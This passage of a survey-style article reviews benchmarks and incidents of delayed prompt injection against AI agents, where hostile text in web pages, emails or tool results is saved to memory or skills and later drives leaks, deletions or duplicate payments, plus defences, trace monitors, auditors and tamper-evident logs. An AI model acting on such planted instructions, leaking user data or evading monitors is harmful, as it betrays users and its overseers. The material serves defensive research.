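Based on the direct tests, a developer would choose Gemini-3.1-Pro, where attacks succeed 6.2% of the time, over DeepSeek-R1, where they succeed 17.9% of the time. But if the agent uses skills, the delayed attack succeeds 92.6% of the time against Gemini-3.1-Pro and 57.4% against DeepSeek-R1. If the agent only carries over its conversation history, Gemini-3.1-Pro again looks like the better choice. A single overall score for delayed attacks would therefore not help the developer much either.

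Delay doesn't always help the attacker. Direct attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in six of 162 cases (3.7%), but none succeeded when the instruction was stored in the conversation history for later. Testing only that delayed version would have missed all six failures. Across all models, strategies and kinds of storage, delayed attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in 57 of 63 comparisons, equally often in three and less often in three.

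A low attack success rate in a delayed test can also mean that the model is bad at using its storage. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of an older open model, Qwen3. When they put corrupted facts in skills, the attack succeeded 1.3% of the time on the smallest version and 53.7% on the largest. When they put the same kind of attack in the conversation history, which the agent can read without a storage tool, it succeeded 88.0% of the time on the smallest version and 75.3% on the largest. The smallest version probably failed to update or read its skills, rather than resisting the attack on them. Replacing such a model with a more capable one could make the agent easier to attack.

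### How close is the match?

The direct and delayed versions of a case have the same goal but different wording. The direct version orders the agent to act at once, while the delayed version placed in the conversation history presents the same action as an unfinished request from the user. Li and colleagues refined the delayed wording for each strategy and kind of storage on a separate model, using cases they left out of the benchmark. They describe no similar refinement of the direct wording, so a better-worded direct attack might have succeeded more often.

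The cue that triggers a delayed instruction can greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. Li and colleagues varied this cue in a follow-up test with retained instructions in the conversation history. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the attack succeeded in 12% of cases when the cue was a particular tool call, and in 72% to 88% when it was something in the user's message, such as a deadline. The 13.0% for this model in the table therefore applies to one type of cue, and other delayed attacks could succeed much more often.

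In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same text to measure both immediate and later effects. Their original texts succeeded more often in the planting session than in an average later task. But they average over whatever tasks come next, while Li and colleagues choose a later request that should set off the attack. The two results are compatible because an attack can be weak in most later sessions but strong in one where the request sets it off.

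For retained requests for missing information, the direct rate of 0.5% is low partly because of how the test defines success. Within a single request, the agent has to ask the user for the missing detail and finish the harmful action, and a run in which it acts without the right details doesn't count. In the cases about private data, agents called a tool that could disclose the data in 28 of 448 direct runs, but only one run met the full condition. The official rates for these cases are 0.2% for direct attacks and 26% for delayed ones. Counting every call to a disclosing tool would raise them to 6% and 41%. The delayed rate would then still be about seven times the direct rate, down from more than a hundred times.

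The delayed rate for this strategy also depends on the user. A language model plays the user and provides the details the agent asks for unless it explicitly refuses, whereas a real user who had asked for coffee shops might wonder why the agent wanted a repository ID. Agents obtained everything they needed in 51% of delayed runs, and the attack succeeded in 62% of those.

In the tests with corrupted facts, the direct and delayed versions differ in who asks for the action. In the direct version, the attacker writes text instructing the agent to do something like delete a product. In the delayed version, the user asks for a deletion, and the attacker has only changed which product it applies to. An agent could reasonably be more willing to act on the user's request. That request also always leaves out the detail the attacker changed, so the agent has to look it up. A closer baseline would put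 the false fact and the user's request in the same interaction. Without it, the rise from 14% to 56% combines the effect of the delay with the effect of corrupting a fact instead of giving an order.

The test agent's instructions also make delayed attacks easier, because they require the agent to read its entire memory at the start of each request and the relevant skills before using other tools. The results may therefore not apply to products that retrieve only the closest matches from memory.

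Scoring is a smaller concern. Li and colleagues found language model judges too unreliable for this task, so they use a separate rule for each case. The rule lists the tool calls the agent must make, their order, and the values they must contain, such as the attacker's address. A program checks the trace against the rule. Three models prepared the rules: one proposed, one criticised and one decided.

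Two graduate annotators independently audited 100 randomly chosen cases. They agreed on whether the rule was correct in 97 cases, including nine where both judged it incorrect. They also agreed in 97 cases on whether the run had met the rule. If the sample is typical, roughly a tenth of the rules are faulty, which could move a success rate by about ten percentage points at most. An error of that size would matter greatly for GPT-5.4's direct rate of 3.7%, but it could hardly explain the 42-point gap for corrupted facts.

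### More turns or stored content?

A delayed attack spans more than one request, and longer attacks may succeed more often even when the agent stores nothing. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 644 cases in 28 environments. The benchmark covers five kinds of multi-turn attack, only one of which uses the agent's memory.

One of the other four, task injection, spreads hostile text over several tool results in the same conversation. Each piece leads the agent a little further from the user's task towards the attacker's. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a standard attack that puts a single urgent message in a tool result. The figures are success rates in percent.

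| Model | Single message | Spread over several turns | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 50.7 | 86.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For GPT-5.1, the rate rose tenfold without any use of memory, so an ordinary multi-turn test could find these failures. The longer attack also adapts its text to the agent's replies, so the number of turns isn't the only difference. But when Jiang and colleagues varied the two separately, extra turns helped the attacker more than extra rounds of rewriting.

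Li and colleagues' results suggest a similar division. In the conversation-history setting, the hostile text stays in the context, so the agent doesn't need to save or retrieve anything. For retained instructions, this setting raises the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 27.0%. Memory raises it to 32.4% and skills to 39.2%, so most of the increase occurs without a separate store. For corrupted facts, attacks are most effective through the conversation history.

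The models varied widely around these averages, though. GPT-5.4 resisted every instruction retained in its conversation history but followed about 35% of those retained in memory or skills. DeepSeek-R1 followed 74.1% of those in its history and only 21.6% of those in memory. A multi-turn test would have caught most of the problem with DeepSeek-R1 but none of it with GPT-5.4.

In the main benchmark, the second request comes in the same session as the first, even when the planted text is saved to memory or a skill. The agent may still have the original tool result in its context, so the memory column doesn't show the effect of memory alone. To test what persists after a session ends, Li and colleagues took the cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus or Qwen3.5-Flash had saved the planted text but the attack had failed, and tried a second trigger in a new session.

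With Qwen3.5-Plus and retained instructions in memory, 41.0% of the successful writes led to harm in the original session, and 85.6% had done so after the second trigger. A second chance would naturally raise the total, but the attack succeeded in the new session in about 76% of the cases that had failed the first time, far above the original 41.0%. Ending the session seems to have made these attacks more likely to work.

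One possible reason is that the agent could see in the original session that the instruction came from a tool result, but in the new session it saw only a note in its own memory. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't apply generally, because the same model's total barely changed for instructions retained in skills, from 27.2% to 28.6%. The total rose from 60.7% to 94.3% for corrupted facts in memory.

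When Li and colleagues tried to plant lasting instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the attack did no harm in 105 of the 162 original runs, but the agent still saved the text in 82 of those 105 (78%). A developer who sees an attack fail and then resets the session may therefore leave the more dangerous part, the saved instructions, in place.

Conversation history also becomes less useful to the attacker as more requests go by. Li and colleagues planted corrupted facts in Qwen3.5-Plus and delayed the trigger to as late as the 20th interaction. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% through conversation history, from 49.3% to 42.7% through memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills. A test with only two requests would have made history and skills look about equally dangerous.

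Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, measured delay in whole sessions. They planted a rule in Claude Code, a coding agent, and gave it the same later task after zero, two or four unrelated sessions. Among cases in which the agent had saved the rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With each model, nine attacks stopped working by the fourth session, but three that had failed at first began to work, so a tester who sees no harm after one delay can't assume that a longer delay is safe.

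AgentLAB's memory attack also suggests that storage matters separately. Task injection never succeeded against Claude-4.5, but memory poisoning succeeded 38.8% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, task injection succeeded 21.5% of the time and memory poisoning 51.3%. The weaker models showed the opposite pattern, with Qwen-3 at 93.1% for task injection and 48.0% for memory poisoning. These numbers aren't a matched comparison, because the two attacks have different goals. The planted memory entries make the agent more willing to carry out a later request that it would normally refuse.

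### Tests that always start a new session

Several other benchmarks end the session between planting an attack and triggering it, but they have no single-request baseline. They can show that delayed attacks work and where they fail, but not how many of the agents' failures a single-request test would have missed.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, built 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. After the agent processed the hostile content, they discarded the conversation and kept only the stored files, memory and tool data. On average across five models, the agent saved the content in 77.4% of runs. The content came back in 86.3% of those runs, and it achieved the attacker's goal in 64.6% of the runs in which it came back. The whole attack succeeded in 41.9% of all runs.

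Attacks usually failed for different reasons at each stage. In 71% of the cases where the agent didn't save the content, it had explicitly refused to. When saved content didn't come back, the agent usually hadn't searched for it (79%). That is weak protection, because a different request might prompt the search. Content saved where the agent always loads it came back every time, compared with about half the time for content the agent has to look up.

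Xie and colleagues also found that false facts succeeded most often, in 73.6% of runs, compared with 35.5% for attacks that change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those that change its preferences when choosing between options. Li and colleagues likewise found that corrupted facts succeed more often than retained instructions. Xie and colleagues would probably class the false preference in the invoice case as an attack on the agent's actions, since it makes the agent send an extra email.

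Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher rates for preferences and other changes in conversational behaviour. When the later request was related to the false memory, the complete attack changed the agent's behaviour in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Their planted preferences are statements about the user, which an assistant is supposed to respect, while the preferences planted in Xie and colleagues' test have to override criteria the agent already has for its choice.

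With unrelated requests, the complete attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases. Poor retrieval explains only part of this, because agents mostly ignored the false memory even when it was in their context. When the memory was meant to change an agent's actions, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. A delayed test with an unrelated second request could therefore miss the same failures as a single-request test.

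The wording of the attack also mattered. An earlier attack, which hides the false memory in a fake user review, got GPT-5.4 to save memories about behaviour 3.0% of the time, compared with 99.4% for Pulipaka and colleagues' optimised text. Both tests used the same agent and memory, so a low rate in a delayed test may only mean that the attack text was weak.

Wang and colleagues report that when agents had saved a rule, they followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions, often while completing the user's task normally. The first request explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which makes the rule easier to save. Wang and colleagues also caution that the rates do not isolate the effect of memory, because other stored material can carry over too.

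In a smaller test with web page images, Wang and colleagues did include a control without hostile content. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 made the attacker's choice in 40.0% of later sessions after seeing a hostile image, and in 2.5% after a clean one. This shows that the planted content caused most of the harm, but not whether the agent would have made the same choice immediately, which a single-request test would measure.

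### A replication with working tools

Tests with simulated tools do not show whether the same attacks work in real software. Li and colleagues repeated their test in OpenCode, a coding agent that people use in practice, with working web retrieval, files, databases and a local test server. They gave it 150 artificial tasks, 50 for each of the three strategies, and added the hostile text to a web page that the agent retrieved.

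The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but the models had different weaknesses. Attacks using retained instructions succeeded 46% of the time with Qwen3.5-Plus and 18% with DeepSeek-V3.2, while those using corrupted facts succeeded 60% and 74% of the time, respectively. An attack counted as a success only if the agent found and retrieved the page, kept its planted content and carried out the harmful action during the later request.

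The OpenCode replication is good evidence that delayed attacks work outside a simulation. But Li and colleagues report no direct-test rates for OpenCode, so we can't tell how many of those attacks a direct test would have caught.

### Defences against delayed attacks

Li and colleagues tried three defences on four of their models, with 450 delayed cases per model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time.

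- Adding a warning to the agent's instructions that tool results, memory and skills may be unreliable reduced this to 21.4%.
- Having a safety model label suspicious tool results reduced it to 19.8%.
- Having another model check tool results and block unsafe writes to memory and skills reduced it to 16.4%.

The last defence worked best on average, but about half of the attacks still succeeded. A third of the cases used the conversation history, where there is no write to block. For Qwen3.5-Flash, labelling suspicious results did slightly better (9.8% against 11.3%). The comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show how often these defences blocked something the user wanted saved.

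Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether defences stop the agent from saving false memories. Telling the agent not to save memories from outside content had little effect on GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of false memories about behaviour. Automatically optimised instructions cut the rate to between 0% and 6.2% across the six models. When the attacker could adapt to this defence, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Testing only with a fixed attack would have made the defence look almost equally good for all six models.

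Xie and colleagues found that existing filters did poorly. They ran four open-source classifiers on the hostile content, once when it arrived and again when it came back from storage. The best classifier caught 14.8% of attacks on arrival and 36.2% on return. None of the others caught more than 3.7% on arrival. The figures for the later stage cover only content that the agent had saved and loaded again, so the rise doesn't prove that filters work better there. But it suggests that checking content again when it is loaded could catch attacks missed on arrival.

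Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against both task injection and memory poisoning, showing whether a defence that works within one conversation also works against stored content. One defence repeats the user's request at every step, and the other is a classifier that looks for hostile instructions in tool results. The success rates below are averages over their six models, in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Repeated request | Classifier |
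|---|---|---|---|
| Task injection in one conversation | 54 | 47 | 12 |
| Memory poisoning | 51 | 32 | 38 |

A developer who tested only task injection would choose the classifier, which did best by a wide margin. Against memory poisoning, repeating the request worked slightly better than the classifier, which let through most of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Storage may not be the only reason the classifier did poorly there. Jiang and colleagues' attacking model refines the memory texts until a judge rates them as inconspicuous, so the classifier probably had less to detect.

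## Can a test show whether an attack was noticed and its record is intact?

The defence tests so far count how many attacks still succeed, not how many anyone would notice. An attack can succeed and still be noticed, for example if a monitor flags the copied invoice a minute after it goes out. An attack can also fail without anyone noticing. If the memory system never retrieves the false preference, no copy of the invoice goes out, but nobody gets a warning and the preference stays in the store.

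A single label for each run hides this difference. For example, LAAF, by Atta and colleagues, matches text patterns in the model's reply and counts the attack as blocked if the model says it has detected an injection. Signs of refusal also override signs of compliance, so a model that objected to an instruction but carried it out would count as having blocked the attack. Testers should count that run as a successful attack that the model noticed.

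### Where and when the alarm comes

A useful test records the stage at which each alarm came, how long after planting, and what harm the attack had already done. In the invoice case, a check could raise an alarm at any of these points:

| Point | What a check could flag | Time since planting | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, email arrives | Wording that looks like an instruction | Not yet planted | None |
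| Monday, memory write | A user preference that came from a stranger's email | None | None |
| Thursday, retrieval | An entry from an untrusted source | Three days | None |
| Thursday, before sending | A recipient the user did not name | Three days | None, if the check stops the email |
| Friday, log review | A copy sent to an outside address | Four days | One leaked invoice |

Counting the delay in requests also helps, because an agent that handles a hundred requests a day has many more chances to do harm in the same time than one that handles two.

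Each check's detection rate should be calculated only over the runs in which it had something to detect. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the agent tried to send the copy in 12 of 100 runs. Suppose a check on outgoing email flags nine of those 12. It catches 75% of the attempts but raises an alarm in only 9% of all runs. In another 15 runs, the preference stayed in memory but was not retrieved, so this check had nothing to flag even though the memory was contaminated.

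An average detection delay can mislead if it leaves out runs with no alarm. A monitor that catches one attack within a minute and misses the other 99 would have an average delay of under a minute. A clearer report gives the share of attacks detected by the end of the planting session, before any harm, and by the end of the test. The tester also has to run the same tasks without hostile content to count false alarms, since a check that flags every email would detect every attack.

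### How detection chances combine

Agents often have several checks, and Atta and colleagues get the combined effect wrong. They assume *n* independent classifiers, where classifier *i* detects the hostile text with probability *d*(*i*), and give the combined chance of detection as

*d*(1) × *d*(2) × … × *d*(*n*).

This is the chance that every classifier raises an alarm. If one alarm is enough, the chance of detection is

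1 − (1 − *d*(1)) × (1 − *d*(2)) × … × (1 − *d*(*n*)).

Two checks that each catch half of all attacks therefore catch 75% between them. Atta and colleagues' formula gives 25%, which would mean that adding a second filter makes detection less likely. They use the formula to argue that layering disguises helps an attacker. That could still be true if each extra disguise makes every check less reliable, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the detection rates separately.

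Multiplying the checks' detection rates is correct if the system raises an alarm only when all its checks agree. A developer might choose this to reduce false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of harmless emails, both flag only 0.25% of them, while at least one flags 9.75%. But the system then catches only 25% of attacks.

Both formulas assume that the checks are independent, but similar filters tend to miss the same texts. For two checks, the general rule is

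*P*(at least one alarm) = *d*(1) + *d*(2) − *P*(both).

Two checks that each catch 50% of attacks together catch 50% if they catch exactly the same attacks, 75% if they are independent, and 100% if each catches what the other misses.

Two filters' misses can be correlated simply because some attacks are harder to spot. Suppose half of the attacks are blatant and half are subtle, and each filter catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that the filters miss attacks independently within each group. Each filter catches 50% overall. Together they catch 99% of the blatant attacks and 19% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall. The second filter catches only 18% of the attacks that get past the first.

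Sometimes the published rates are low enough to show that the combined rate must also be low, even when the correlation is unknown. Xie and colleagues ran four filters on arriving content. The best caught 14.8% of attacks and each of the others caught at most 3.7%, so the four together could not have caught more than 25.9%, even if no two had caught the same attack.

A tester can avoid the assumption by recording every check's result without stopping the run, then counting the runs with at least one alarm. This does no harm in a test environment with no real invoices.

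### Monitoring what the agent does

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, October 2025) was an early attempt to detect attacks from an agent's trace. The system learns from logs of normal tool calls which tools usually follow which. It splits long runs into short recurring sequences and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. It flags a new run that contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

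The researchers built 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. On the hospital agent, the best version caught 96.3% of abnormal traces, and 96.7% of its alarms were correct. On the purchasing agent, the best version caught 93.3%, and 94.0% of its alarms were correct. In a red-team exercise at a technology company, the system found 132 of 140 planted irregularities in the order or content of an agent's steps.

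The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary use. The published accuracy figures imply that the test used about as many normal traces as abnormal ones, and that the best hospital version wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal ones. If one trace in a thousand were abnormal, fewer than 3% of that version's alarms would be correct.

TraceAegis also analyzes only tool calls. On Thursday, it might flag the second email as an unfamiliar step. On Monday, it would have no unusual tool call to flag if the memory system saved the preference automatically after the session.

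Later work moves the decision to just before an action takes effect. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with content that influences a run over several steps while the agent still completes its task. In one case, an agent processing refunds read a note falsely stating that an earlier refund had never arrived. It checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then paid $3,612.59 again and listed the payment in an otherwise complete report.

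They paired 479 successful attacks with clean runs of the same tasks and marked which messages and tool calls advanced the attack. This gave 3,112 decisions for an auditor, which is a separate model that sees the run so far and must pass or block the next proposed action. Their own auditor traces each part of the action to its source, such as the text that supplied an email's recipient. It blocks the action only if a source that an attacker could reach had an unjustified effect on the action.

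| Auditor | Attack steps blocked, Claude Code | Other actions blocked, Claude Code | Attack steps blocked, Codex | Other actions blocked, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New auditor | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS, an earlier auditor | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |

This is a large improvement, but false blocks accumulate over a run. Runs contain about three such decisions on average, so if each has an independent 6% chance of error, about 18% of clean runs would have at least one wrongly blocked action. The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not target the auditor. The scores come from replaying recorded runs, so they do not show what an agent would try next after a block.

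AARM intervenes at the same point, before the agent acts. This timing matters because an invoice can't be recalled once it has been sent. Errico requires the system to intercept each action and compare it with the organisation's policy and the session's history, including the user's request, earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. The system can then allow the action, deny it, change it, ask a person to approve it, or defer it until more information is available. For example, a policy might generally allow external email but deny it once the agent has read personal data.

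The session history is weaker evidence for delayed attacks, because Thursday's history contains the retrieved preference but not the email it came from, unless the memory system stored the source with the entry. Errico lists tracking the source of memory entries among the controls against memory poisoning. AARM is a specification, so it describes what a system should do but doesn't show how often it would catch an attack.

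### Little evidence on trace tampering

All of this monitoring depends on an accurate record. LAAF's trace-tampering stage scored only the model's replies under a system prompt describing audit logging, so it does not show whether an attacker could alter the record.

None of the studies discussed here measures how often hostile content could lead an agent to falsify or alter records. Liu, Han and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the event record. Researchers who do study false or altered records usually make the changes themselves, which tests only whether a defence would reveal them. A low or high score for trace tampering is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester had a real log and something to compare it with.

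### What the log has to contain

A log can also be accurate but too sparse to explain an attack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every transfer of information inside an agent, including when it reads outside content, shortens its context, writes to memory or loads a memory entry. Each record identifies the input, the output and where the information came from. An investigator could then start with Thursday's email, find the memory entry that supplied the address, and trace that entry back to the message the agent read on Monday.

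The researchers compared logs on 240 runs, half of which had a fault they had introduced. A log of tool calls alone was enough to detect 16.7% of the faults, while the full record was enough to detect 98.3%, with no false alarms in either case. The percentages were the same for finding the step where the problem began. When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs from the full record, that step could be found in only 48.3% of faulty runs.

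The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the faults came from six families of 20 runs each, and several families involve events that a tool log isn't designed to record. The 16.7% of faults found with the tool log is 20 of 120, the size of one family. With stored attacks, though, a tool log may still have no record of the memory write on Monday.

Shah and Kathrotia also point out that the history behind a memory entry has to last as long as the entry. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and the preference takes effect after 60, the investigator can find the harmful action but not the email that caused it.

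### Comparing the log with a second record

To test whether a log is intact, a tester needs a reference trace, which is a separate record of the same run kept where the agent can't write. The tester compares the trace with the log that investigators would normally use, looking for events missing from the log and for logged events that aren't in the trace, which may never have happened.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a constructed case much like the invoice one. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, the mail gateway records every delivery, and a separate server records approvals. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the approval server has no matching approval. The agent's log alone would have seemed to support the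 firm's claim. If the approval server's records for that hour had been lost, the right verdict would have been "undecidable" rather than a pass.

A tester can check the record of Thursday's email against the mail gateway, but not the record of Monday's memory write. To check the memory write, the tester could copy the memory store before and after each session and keep the copies where the agent can't reach them.

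*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of this method. The researchers ran coding agents in a sandbox that kept its own record of all traffic with the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. They then removed, added or rewrote one item in copies of the agents' logs. In a test on 84 new runs, with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the logs with the sandbox's record revealed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or rewritten items wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean logs.

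Reading the log without a second record worked much worse. On an earlier set of 115 altered logs, the best of three language models flagged 49% as altered and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

But a difference between the two records does not prove tampering. SWE-agent, a coding agent the researchers ran unmodified, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model made several calls at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. A tester therefore has to compare attacked runs with clean ones before blaming the attack for a gap.

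Second records of this kind seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Their tests covered only fourteen tasks, none longer than seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison works over weeks of stored memory.

### What a hash chain reveals

Some systems protect the log itself with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, which in practice changes whenever the data does. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. If *e*(*i*) is entry number *i* and *H* is the function that computes the hash, then

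*h*(*i*) = *H*(*e*(*i*), *h*(*i*−1)),

with a fixed starting value in place of the missing hash before the first entry. For the invoice attack, the chain works as follows:

1. The recorder writes that the agent read the email, and stores the hash of this entry.
2. It writes that the memory system saved a preference, and computes the next hash from this entry and the previous hash.
3. It does the same on Thursday when the memory system retrieves the preference and when the agent sends the copy.
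4. Later, a verifier recomputes the hashes from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

If someone changes the entry about the saved preference on Friday, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and the verifier finds the change.

A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when it was recorded. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one agent's log and made the program record false accounts of 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the others. The chain passed verification every time, but comparing the log with the outside record revealed all 28 falsehoods.

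The chain alone also cannot reveal that the end of the log is missing. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the entries after Wednesday are missing, the log looks like a complete one that ended on Wednesday. The verifier can detect the loss only by comparing the log with a separately stored record of the latest hash and the number of entries. Storing the hash separately also protects against someone with full control of the log replacing all of it.

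In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these limits on a simulated log of 10,000 events. A simple hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing them only at the last entry. An additional hash over each batch of 100 events revealed those as well. But when they created two different continuations of the same log, each passed verification on its own, and only comparison with hashes published elsewhere revealed the conflict. They also note that if an action bypasses the recorder, there is no entry for the chain to protect.

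The more often the system sends its latest hash elsewhere, the less of the log remains exposed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes such a log for robots, suggests sending the hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings. In the invoice test, the tester should save the hash and entry count outside the agent's reach after each session, and again as soon as the agent sends an email. If the tester saved them only on Monday, the log could lose everything from Thursday and still pass.

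## Do attacks on deployed products pass through these stages?

Most of the evidence so far comes from agents that researchers set up for their own tests. Researchers have also attacked products that people use every day, and some companies already try to plant content in the memory of AI assistants. Brodt and colleagues collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of the seven promptware stages each one reached.

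### Counting stages in 36 cases

An attack on Google Assistant from August 2025 shows how the stages are counted. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing hostile text. When the victim asks about upcoming events, the assistant reads the text (initial access). The text tells the assistant to take on a new role (privilege escalation) and to wait until the victim types an ordinary word of thanks. The assistant then opens the Zoom app (lateral movement), which streams video of the victim (action on objective). The invitation stays in the calendar, and the assistant may read it again whenever the victim asks about events, which counts as persistence. The attack includes neither reconnaissance nor command and control, so the total is five stages.

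Their table of cases gives these totals:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

Brodt and colleagues write in the abstract that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, but in the introduction they write at least 15. Their table has 22, seven from 2024 and 15 from the last period, so the introduction's figure fits only the last period. The abstract's figure is correct as a minimum, but they don't explain it. It may be a slip, since 21 is also the total number of cases in the last period. One passage also counts two five-stage attacks in 2024 where the table has three, so the table seems more reliable than the text.

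The longest attacks grew from three stages in 2023 to five in March 2024, with an email worm called Morris II that copied itself into outgoing messages. Brodt and colleagues describe this growth as taking three years, but no later case has more than five stages. The average rose by about one stage between 2023 and 2024 and has hardly changed since, though the 2023 figure is based on only three cases. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, but with so few cases, the rise could easily be chance. Products also changed during this time. For example, attackers could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory only after ChatGPT gained a memory feature.

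All 36 cases have an entry and a harmful result, and 33 have privilege escalation, so three stages are close to a starting point. A fourth usually means persistence, which 17 of the 22 longer attacks have. But persistence covers quite different situations:

- In nine cases, the hostile text sits in an outside source, such as an email or a calendar, and returns only if a later request leads the application to retrieve it.
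- In six cases, the text comes back in every later interaction.
- In one case the text persists in a code repository, and in another only until the session ends.

The six attacks whose text always comes back are the most similar to the invoice attack, so six out of 36 is a more useful figure than 22 for a tester interested in that kind of attack.

The coding also involves judgement. For three of the 22 longer attacks, the entry under privilege escalation describes only an automatic retrieval or tool call. The model may not have done anything it would normally refuse, so a stricter coder might count three stages in these attacks instead of four.

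Reconnaissance appears in only one case, and command and control in two. Brodt and colleagues also reviewed 21 types of defence and found none aimed at reconnaissance, compared with three each for command and control and lateral movement. The table counts only probing done through the injected text, not an attacker's study of the product beforehand, so the lack of defences against reconnaissance may matter more than the single case suggests.

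### Feasibility, not frequency

Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers. Researchers have good reason to publish the longest chain they can build, while an attacker who gets the data in three stages has no reason to add a fourth. The cases show that attacks with four or five stages are possible on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google Assistant, but not how often such attacks happen or what share of real attacks have that many stages.

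Not all the targets were deployed products, either. For three of the seven longer attacks from 2024, the table lists a general type of system, such as "email assistants", instead of a named product. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real financial loss, but the attack had only three stages and no persistence.

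### Three demonstrations

In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory to create a lasting leak of a user's conversations. A first post on his blog Embrace The Red, titled *ChatGPT*, examined three routes into the memory: connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on the same blog, describes the full attack on the macOS app. The user asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document, and the text there causes ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory. ChatGPT then loads the instruction into every new conversation. From then on, the app sends the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server through image requests that the user may not notice.

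Rehberger recorded the whole chain on video, from the web page to the data arriving at the server, so he observed each stage directly. This was a demonstration, and he reports no use of it by real attackers.

OpenAI took a long time to close the leak. Rehberger reported the image route in April 2023, before the memory feature existed. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check on image addresses, but only in the web application. The macOS and Android apps, released later, lacked effective protection. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the app in September.

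In July, between the report and the fix, Rehberger's original text stopped working, and he had to find new text that worked. A tester who kept resending the original would have thought the problem was solved two months before it was.

The September fix stopped the leak through images, but web pages and documents could still get ChatGPT to save false memories, as Rehberger pointed out at the time. Of the five conditions for the invoice leak, OpenAI had made the last one (sending the data) harder to meet, but planted content could still be written to memory, survive there and be retrieved. A tester who repeated the attack after the update and checked only for leaked data would have recorded a pass, even though the hostile instruction was still in memory.

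Later attacks exploited the remaining weaknesses. In October 2024 Rehberger published a version in which the planted memory sends ChatGPT to a web page for new instructions, so the attacker can change the attack without planting another memory. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first command and control carried out entirely through prompts. They also list ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT that arrives in an email or file, persists in memory, leaks data and spreads by copying itself.

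The security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated a similar attack on an agent it had built for the purpose. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published by the company's research group in October 2025, describes a travel assistant running on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform. When a session ends on this platform, a language model summarises it. The summary then becomes part of the agent's instructions in every later session, and developers can keep it for up to 365 days. The attack had four steps:

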